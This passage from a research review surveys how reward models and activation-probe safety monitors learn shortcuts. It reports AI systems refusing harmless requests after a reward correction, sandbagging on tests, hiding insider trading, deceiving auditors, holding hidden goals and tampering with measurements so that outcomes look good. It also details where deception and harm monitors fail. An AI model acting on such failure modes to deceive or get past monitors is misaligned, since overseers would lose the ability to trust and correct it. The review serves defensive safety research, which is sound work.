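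Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) automated a related idea by pairing each prompt with answers written for other prompts and labelling those answers as the losers. The losing answers can be long and well formatted, so length and formatting no longer indicate a winner. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the method's guarantee depends on an assumed causal diagram and on the rule that an answer to another prompt always loses.

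Reweighting existing pairs takes less work than writing new ones. For questions about images, Li, Wen and colleagues give more weight to pairs that a reward model can't judge from the text alone. But reweighting can have side effects. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted preference pairs according to their estimated effect on a benchmark that tests for style biases, accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. The method had reduced the weight of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the new reward model favoured refusing harmless requests.

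Length can also be informative. Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to reduce its influence: balancing the lengths in the training data, and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

### Removing an attribute inside the network

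Some shortcuts arise because raters with different objectives write different types of prompts. Someone testing for harmful behaviour writes provocative prompts and judges the answers by their safety, while someone who wants help writes ordinary prompts and judges the answers by their usefulness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, studied whether a reward model can separate the rater's objective from the type of prompt. They used a public dataset with a helpful half and a harmless half, and added synthetic labels to each half based on the other half's objective.

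Their simplest model receives the objective as an extra input. A second model computes one shared representation of the prompt and answer, then uses a separate output head for each objective. The third model adds an adversary, a small network that tries to predict the objective from the shared representation. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta, w}\;\max_{\varphi}\;\; \mathcal{L}_R(\theta, w) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \varphi)$$

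where $\theta$ are the weights of the shared network, $w$ those of the two heads and $\varphi$ those of the adversary. $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's prediction error. The shared network is rewarded for making the adversary fail, so it has to discard information about the type of prompt, for which the objective serves as a stand-in.

Separate heads improved accuracy on prompts whose type didn't match the objective, and the adversary improved it further, especially when mismatches were rare in training. When training had no mismatches, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched prompts, where guessing gives 50%.

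The method needs a record of each rater's objective, which most preference datasets lack. It may also discard too much information about the type of task. A good reward model needs some of that information because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, the ideal length differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing.

Reward models can struggle to separate two criteria even when both are legitimate. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then varied the correlation between the two in the training data. On test data where they were negatively correlated, accuracy was 64.5% after training with no correlation and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset they drew on is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preference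 data in which researchers deliberately vary one factor at a time.

### Unlabelled answers from the new conditions

A developer who can't name the shortcut may still know where the reward model will be used. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use labelled preferences from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled prompts and answers from a target domain, such as Korean. Their method, DIAL, adds a critic $d$ to the reward model and trains the shared network $\theta$ against it:

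$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{d}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d]$$

With a limit on how steep the critic can be, the maximum is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. The network reduces this distance between the two domains' representations while also learning the source preferences. Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter model:

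| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 66% |
| Clean text to noisy internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 73% |
| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to full essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did as well as training on labelled target data when transferring between languages, but fell far short of it on essays. A simpler method that also trained the model to predict the text of preferred answers reached 0.562 on essays.

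Wu and Choudhury also planted a shortcut in the source data. The reward model had to find the odd one out among five foods, and the other four always came from one category, such as fruit. The rule "choose whatever isn't fruit" works on that data but fails when the other four are vegetables. Training on source labels alone gave about 20% accuracy on new categories, the same as guessing, while training with DIAL produced a rule that transferred.

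But matching the two domains doesn't guarantee that good answers in one are matched with good answers in the other. If every good target answer lines up with a bad source answer and vice versa, the domains match perfectly but every preference is reversed. In Wu and Choudhury's example of this, the source task is to find a vegetable among fruit and the target task is to find a fruit among vegetables. The network can align fruit with vegetables and keep the rule "not fruit".

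They also applied DIAL during reinforcement learning. After each round, they adapted the reward model to the language model's latest answers, which served as the target domain. On prompts that the language model should either answer or refuse, its true performance rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was better on held-out prompts. This is one of the few corrections that use answers from the language model being trained.

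### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Reinforcement learning can also undo the benefit of a correction. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model for 600 steps, subtracting $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, and repeated each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-form answers, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

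| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The strong penalty cut TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points, and the model's stated confidence became less informative. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. There was no consistent change in how often the model abandoned an answer after the user objected, a common test for sycophancy.

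Lamparth and colleagues call such a shift from one bias to another "reward bias substitution". They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which makes answers longer, and that the reward model already scored confident answers higher. Evidence from other work makes this plausible, but they didn't check whether the reward model did so for these outputs. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy under the strong penalty. The experiment used only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

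A reward model corrected for length bias could also come to favour sycophancy instead. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour them, though this correlation alone doesn't show that it would.

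### Why test scores can miss a substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two trained language models, one trained on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward:

| Average true reward | No other shortcut changes | Another shortcut changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
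| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A further label covers corrections whose class depends on the choice of test answers, as in the simulation with squared length.

They then prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true reward of every answer. The proof is a small example. Each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, and the reward model adds all three although only quality matters. The starting language model produces these features from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, variance one and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the reward gives the features weights $\mathbf{c}$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty has average features of

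$$\frac{\Sigma\,\mathbf{c}}{\beta}$$

Subtracting length changes $\mathbf{c}$ from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,1,1)$. Average confidence therefore changes by minus its correlation with length, divided by $\beta$, and so does average quality. For $\beta = 1$ and four different starting models:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
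|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting language model. They use the same test answers, the same two rewards and the same true reward, so their test scores are also the same.

The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in the middle two rows, so confidence falls there. This fall still counts as substitution because the definition includes any change in another shortcut. A correction that raised quality and reduced two biases at once would therefore count as a "contaminated" success, which seems too harsh.

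Test scores can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-$n$ selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. The proof also requires test answers from a different source than the starting model. If the answers come from that model, a developer can weight each one by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate the averages after training. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

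A second theorem gives a sufficient test. The developer trains language models with and without the correction, or selects answers with each reward, and measures the average true reward and the average level of every other listed shortcut in the outputs. These averages define the classes, so measuring them determines the class. The measurements are hard to get because the developer needs a judge of quality that doesn't share the reward model's errors and a list of the shortcuts that might change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using two starting models from different families.

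### Correcting many biases at once

If the developer in the last row of the table subtracts confidence as well as length, the reward equals the true reward, but average quality still falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The corrected reward is smaller, so the KL penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point, at a divergence of 0.5 instead of 2. Doubling the corrected reward brings the divergence back to 2 and raises quality to 2.0. If the developer subtracts only length and rescales the reward to reach the same divergence, quality is 1.41, which is worse than the 1.5 with no correction.

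In this example, correcting both shortcuts therefore solves the problem, but correcting only one makes it worse. The example also shows why a developer should report the size of the reward before and after a correction. Halving the reward has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$ but doesn't change ranking accuracy.

Real lists of shortcuts are unlikely to be complete, because reward models can have biases that few developers would think to list. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built an automatic search that proposes possible biases and tests them by rewriting answers without changing the answers' length. They applied it to the reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used in their length-penalty experiment. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that a separate language model judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details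 and a made-up quotation from a named official.

Correcting several features on the test answers also doesn't guarantee that they stay corrected once training changes the answers. If two features are correlated with each other and with quality, removing both may remove useful information. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that even a successful test of many features can only rule out substitution among the features measured. An incomplete list can miss a substitution like the one in the image study, where correcting for backgrounds made errors from a second object more common.

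### The evidence for named corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. Five had a setting in which the true reward fell, though for two of them the fall appeared only in the review's own tests. One of these five is the probe that improved four of five reward models. Twelve others reported better results on the outputs of trained or selected models but didn't track enough other shortcuts to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on true reward in such outputs. None of the 30 gave enough evidence to show a fully successful mitigation by the review's standard, but this doesn't prove that the methods fail.

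That probe provides some of the strongest evidence for named corrections. It needed only long and short answers to the same prompts and no retraining of the reward model. It raised one reward model's accuracy at choosing correct solutions to school arithmetic problems from 32.8% to 36.4%, and changed the accuracy of the other four by at most 0.2 points. By contrast, the curve fitted across prompts lowered the Allen model's accuracy on the same problems from 71.5% to 67.9%. The length correction in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* didn't lower quality. Correcting a known bias can therefore be worthwhile even when others remain, and unlike averaging reward models, it can reduce an error that they all share.

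When a correction lowers the true reward, the developer can try subtracting only part of the feature. If subtracting some fraction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong; otherwise, the feature probably carried information about quality that the reward model needs.

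## Monitors tested on unfamiliar inputs

A developer can subtract a bias from a score only after finding it. For monitors, researchers have mostly looked for such biases in probes, the small classifiers that read a language model's activations.

### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang and colleagues' probes missed most of the harmful requests in an unfamiliar collection. To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same prompts as the probes. Most of these classifiers were over 95% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. Counting words works almost as well as the probes on such prompts, so the probes' near-perfect scores there are weak evidence that they detect harm.

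The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In a further step, GPT-4o rephrased these harmless prompts. The table shows the accuracy of probes on three language models, using prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests:

| Language model | Original harmful prompts | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, new phrasing |
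|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes wrongly flagged about three quarters of the harmless prompts that kept the original phrasing, but far fewer when the phrasing changed. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

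The training data explain much of this. The harmful prompts came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so phrasing and harm were almost completely correlated. Larger language models didn't solve the problem. After training on one set of forbidden questions, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 7.5% of the requests in an unfamiliar collection, and one on the 70-billion-parameter version caught 0.5%.

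These figures depend on a fixed threshold, however. If every score is lower by the same amount on a new dataset, a probe can miss nearly every harmful prompt and still score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. AUC would not change, because it depends only on how the examples rank. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data for probes trained on synthetic conversations, so its more encouraging result may conflict less with Wang and colleagues' than it seems to.

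### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini that are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts of very different lengths. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, but some test prompts contained whole code repositories and averaged over 900,000 tokens. A harmful request may take up only a tiny part of such a prompt.

The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. If $\mathbf{y}_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small network has processed it, and $\mathbf{q}_h$ and $\mathbf{v}_h$ are learned vectors for attention head $h$, the score is

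$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_h \frac{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{q}_h^\top \mathbf{y}_j)\,\mathbf{v}_h^\top \mathbf{y}_j}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{q}_h^\top \mathbf{y}_j)}$$

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe instead takes the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_h \max_j \mathbf{v}_h^\top \mathbf{y}_j$$

Suppose a probe with one head gives each of 100 harmful tokens a score of 10 and every other token a score of −1, and that attention weights a harmful token $e^5$, or about 148, times as heavily as a harmless one. The total scores would be:

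| Way of combining tokens | 200-token prompt | 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 9.9 | −0.8 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

Attention-weighted averaging preserves the signal in the short prompt, but in the long one, 900,000 harmless tokens outweigh it. Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution, but gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score, about 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts will contain at least one. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried a rolling probe, which takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a single odd token usually has less effect.

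They tested the probes on long prompts and on conversations with several turns. The last column is an average of the error rates on all their tests, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
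| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Rolling probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The rolling probe was trained without long prompts but did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on them, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. No classifier was best on every test. The rolling probe flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 3.3% for the attention probe trained on short prompts, and still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

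The better way of combining tokens solves the problem of a probe that detects the request but loses the signal in the average. It would not help a probe that had learned to detect phrasing instead of harm, because phrasing would raise the maximum too.

### Different kinds of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one probe can detect several kinds of deception, including lies told under pressure and deliberate underperformance on tests. In training, a language model reads the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model was given. The probe doesn't receive the last five tokens, so it can't simply check whether the statement is true.

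Across 2,000 such probes trained on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Varying only the topics in the training data may therefore help little.

The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

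| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on held-out examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen with test labels | 0.797 |

The last row uses oracle selection, so it overstates what a developer could expect. But luck doesn't explain all of the advantage. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best of the 16 specialised probes on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. When they generated new examples of each kind of deception, the probe specialised for that kind beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 kinds, but ranked among the top three specialised probes on only eight.

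In one test, the language model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answered a question about known software problems. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond to a model departing from its assigned role. On the dataset of known facts where such cases were common, the standard probe's AUC was 0.374, worse than guessing. It also flagged harmless fiction.

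The correlations between the probes' scores suggest that the 16 kinds of deception fall into about four groups. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that truth probes trained on different tasks use nearly perpendicular directions. A linear probe trained on one kind of lie gets no useful signal from another kind if the two are represented along perpendicular directions.

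A monitor's signal can even reverse on unfamiliar inputs. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter language model. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.13, meaning it scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie 87% of the time. A probe trained on half of that dataset and tested on the other half reached 0.95, although it read the activations after a follow-up question. The information needed to detect the lies was available, but the ordinary probe used a cue that was reversed in this test.

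Moustafa and colleagues also tried a probe that used products of pairs of activations as well as the activations themselves, but it didn't fix this. Its AUC was 0.12 on the false denials and averaged 0.42 over four datasets, compared with an average of 0.47 for the linear probe. They conclude that the kinds of lie in the training data matter a great deal.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for directions that do carry over. They trained a probe on role-played deception with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on reports in which a model hid its insider trading and on deliberate underperformance. To limit what the probe could use, they took the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most and kept only some of them:

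| Directions the probe could use | Insider-trading reports | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 directions chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 directions chosen with labels from the test domain | 0.929 | 0.832 |

All these probes learned their weights from the role-play data. The last row shows that those data could produce a good probe, but finding it required labels from the new domain. For the middle row, a language model described the examples at the two ends of each direction and judged whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. This step used general knowledge instead of labels to exclude directions that looked like surface cues. The resulting probe closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on underperformance.

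A change of language may be less of a problem for deception probes than a change in the kind of lie. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes transferred between languages even after controlling for prompt length. They also transferred between role-played lies and a bluffing game, and between families of language models, though the results across families were mixed after controlling for length.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

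If a probe trained on one kind of lie fails on others, a natural response is to train it on many kinds. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, including factual questions, deception games and long tool-using sessions. To avoid judging intent, they labelled each transcript by whether the model's last reply contained a statement that the rest of the transcript shows to be false.

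Many transcripts end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label then depends on both the earlier answer and the reply:

| Earlier answer | Reply | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | True |
| Honest | No | False |
| Deceptive | Yes | False |
| Deceptive | No | True |

If the four cases are equally common, neither the earlier answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label on its own. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages. Some families contained lies that a model had written itself, so they added text from other sources to stop authorship from becoming a shortcut.

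They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". Suppose the probe's score for a transcript $T$ with a given reply is

$$s(T, \text{reply}) = a\,d + b(T)$$

where $d$ is 1 if the reply is false and −1 if it is true, and $b(T)$ covers everything else about the transcript, such as its length and topic. Exactly one of the two replies is false, so subtracting one score from the other leaves $2a$ or $-2a$, and $b(T)$ cancels. Real probes need not add up features in this way, but the comparison should still remove much of the influence of length and topic.

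The best probes reached an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of such agent tasks, and 0.980 on another set, BashArena. The best monitors that read the agents' actions as text reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a strict threshold with a 1% false alarm rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so a developer might see more false alarms. On BashArena, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long sessions.

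There is other evidence that a well-chosen question can help a probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that Tillman and Mossing (2025) improved probes on unfamiliar data by adding a description of the monitoring task before reading the activations.

Another test nearly rules out surface cues in the text as the explanation for a probe's success. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so only that model's denial was false. Nothing in the transcripts distinguished the two models, but the probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. Fine-tuning may have changed the activations in other ways, so this result doesn't prove that the probe detects lying.

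Results varied more across eight models with hidden goals. AUC was above 0.90 for five of them but only 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics. A much simpler method, which compares the probability the model itself gives to each reply, had a median AUC of 0.913, about the same as the 0.908 of one of the best probes.

Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. But every training set contained equal numbers of transcripts from all 28 families, so the experiment doesn't test whether more kinds of data help. Natarajan and colleagues' results make it plausible that variety matters, but nobody has trained the same probes on, say, 5 families and then on 28 while holding the number of transcripts fixed.

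Real examples of misbehaviour may be too rare for a dataset of this size. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than using equal numbers of positives and negatives, raised AUC by about 0.05 on spam emails and on an honesty test. On spam text messages, which were not in the email probes' training data, the gain shrank to 0.012, and the probes caught slightly fewer spam messages at a 1% false alarm rate.

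They also had a language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. With 10 or 20 times as many, performance fell, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated text. Synthetic data can thus introduce a new shortcut.

### The diamond in the vault

The most direct test of forced diversity in a monitor comes from work on measurement tampering, where an AI system interferes with several measurements so that an outcome looks good when it isn't. For example, it might change the tests that its code has to pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying how to detect this.

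One dataset consists of short Python programs about a vault that initially contains a diamond. Lines of code representing a protector and a robber can add objects, remove them or change how the vault works. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". All three checks are positive in both real and fake positives. The diamond is still there in a real positive, while in a fake positive the robber has taken it and the checks are positive only because of a hard rock and altered functions.

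A monitor has to separate real positives from fake ones. It can train on 5,000 trusted programs, which are simple enough that the measurements are always right. In those programs, "the diamond is there" and "the measurements are positive" are completely correlated. There are also 20,000 untrusted programs, for which the developer knows the measurements but not what happened to the diamond:

| Untrusted programs | Share | Diamond in the vault | Measurements |
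|---|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 40% | Yes | All positive |
| Fake positives | 10% | No | All positive |
| Negatives | 35% | No | All negative |
| Mixed cases | 15% | No | Some positive |

One of Roger and colleagues' methods, which uses the mixed cases, was the best or close to the best on three of the four datasets. In a mixed case, for example, the vault's description includes "Diamond" but nothing in the vault is as hard as one, so something has probably interfered with a measurement. The method first trains a language model to predict the measurements, then trains a probe on the model's activations to separate mixed cases from trusted programs. When all the measurements are positive, a high probability of tampering from the probe suggests a fake positive.

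Daniels and colleagues instead applied ACE and DivDis, which train two classifier heads to disagree on unlabelled inputs. They ignored the untrusted programs' measurements and used those programs as the unlabelled inputs. One head should learn whether the diamond is there, and the other whether the measurements are positive.

Tampering can make the measurements positive when the diamond is gone, but in this dataset the measurements are almost never negative when the diamond is there. Daniels and colleagues therefore kept only the half of the ACE loss that rewards the diamond head for answering "no" while the measurement head answers "yes". Dropping the other half rules out many ways the heads could disagree that are unrelated to tampering.

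Because tampering works in only one direction, the right head can also be chosen without new labels. It is the one that outputs "no" when the two heads disagree.

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on the diamond programs and on Roger and colleagues' dataset of stories about an AI system that has to meet a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditors:

| Method | Uses untrusted measurements | Diamond programs | Stories |
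|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Yes | Best, AUC 0.985 | Best, AUC 0.961 |
| ACE | No | Within 0.01 of the best | Well above the simple baselines |
| DivDis | No | Above the baselines, below ACE | Above the baselines, well below ACE |

The probing method did better here than in Roger and colleagues' original tests, where it reached about 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that differences in random initialisation and data order explain this, so small gaps between the methods may not be reliable. They repeated each test with eight random seeds.

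The mix rate can help explain why ACE did better than DivDis. The diamond and the measurements disagree only on fake positives, which make up 10% of the untrusted programs, and ACE's lower bound of 0.1 matches this rate. All the measurements are positive for half of the programs, so by the formula for DivDis's ideal mix rate, its loss is lowest when the two heads disagree on half of the programs. DivDis therefore pushes the heads to disagree on many programs where both should give the same answer. A developer with real tampering data would not know the rate and might choose a worse bound for ACE.

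ACE may still be useful where the best method, probing for evidence of tampering, can't work. That method needs tampering attempts that fooled some measurements but not others, and a capable system might never produce any. However, neither ACE nor DivDis has results on the other two datasets. On one of these, where the task is to judge whether a program is correct, none of Roger and colleagues' methods substantially improved on simple baselines. The untrusted programs in the diamond dataset are also more complicated than the trusted ones, so two heads could disagree because of complexity instead of tampering.

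### Combining several detectors

Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialised probes for different kinds of deception, but they didn't test this. The main difficulty would be false alarms. If a developer ran 16 probes that each raised a false alarm on 1% of honest answers, independently of one another, and flagged an answer whenever any probe fired, the overall rate would be

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$$

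Bringing the combined false alarm rate back to 1% would require lowering each probe's rate to about 0.06%, which would make each probe miss more lies. Averaging the scores would avoid the extra false alarms but reduce a strong signal from one probe to a sixteenth of its size.

Existing combinations of detectors mostly serve other purposes. Two of Hollinsworth and colleagues' four probe designs average separate probes from different layers of the language model. On most of the larger models, these did about as well as designs that read all the layers together. On Kimi K3, however, the average of linear probes reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for reading the layers together.

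Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the rest to the model. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either one alone, though the uncertainties were large. The probe and the model work in very different ways, so they may make different mistakes, but nothing in their training encouraged this. The researchers also trained 100 versions of each probe with different random seeds, but kept the best one instead of combining them.

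Probes can differ even when training doesn't penalize similarity. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on separate samples of 500 comments and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between their weights. The probes may still use the same features, because weights can differ along directions that hardly affect the scores.

For linear probes, the gradient-alignment penalty of Teney and colleagues pushes the weight vectors to point in different directions. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) tried something similar with up to 128 harmfulness probes, but their cosine similarities stayed between 0.6 and 0.7, and adding more probes did not help significantly. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025) trained perpendicular probes for truthfulness, but used them to choose which parts of a language model to adjust, not to monitor it.

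### Data, architecture and penalties compared

Varying the training data has the strongest record of any way to make a monitor rely on more features. It can break the correlation between a shortcut and the label, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with four combinations of answer and reply. But developers have to know which correlations to break, or collect enough kinds of data to break them by accident.

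A richer architecture helps when a simple probe can't combine the information it needs. Richer architectures greatly improved the Gemini probes on long prompts, and changing the architecture reduced their overall error far more than picking the best random seed did. But a richer architecture can't specify which of two correlated cues a probe should use, and more flexible probes had no general advantage in Moustafa and colleagues' experiments.

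Diversity penalties have been tested the least on monitors. ACE and DivDis have been tested on two tampering datasets, and there have been attempts at perpendicular probes. Apart from those, the closest example is the attention-entropy penalty for hate speech classifiers, which act on text instead of activations. No published study appears to have tested spectral decoupling, D-BAT or the original gradient-alignment penalty on a probe for deception or harmful requests. No study appears to have compared varied data, a richer architecture and a diversity penalty on the same monitor under the same distribution shift either. Such a comparison would take little compute with linear probes, once suitable labelled test data existed.
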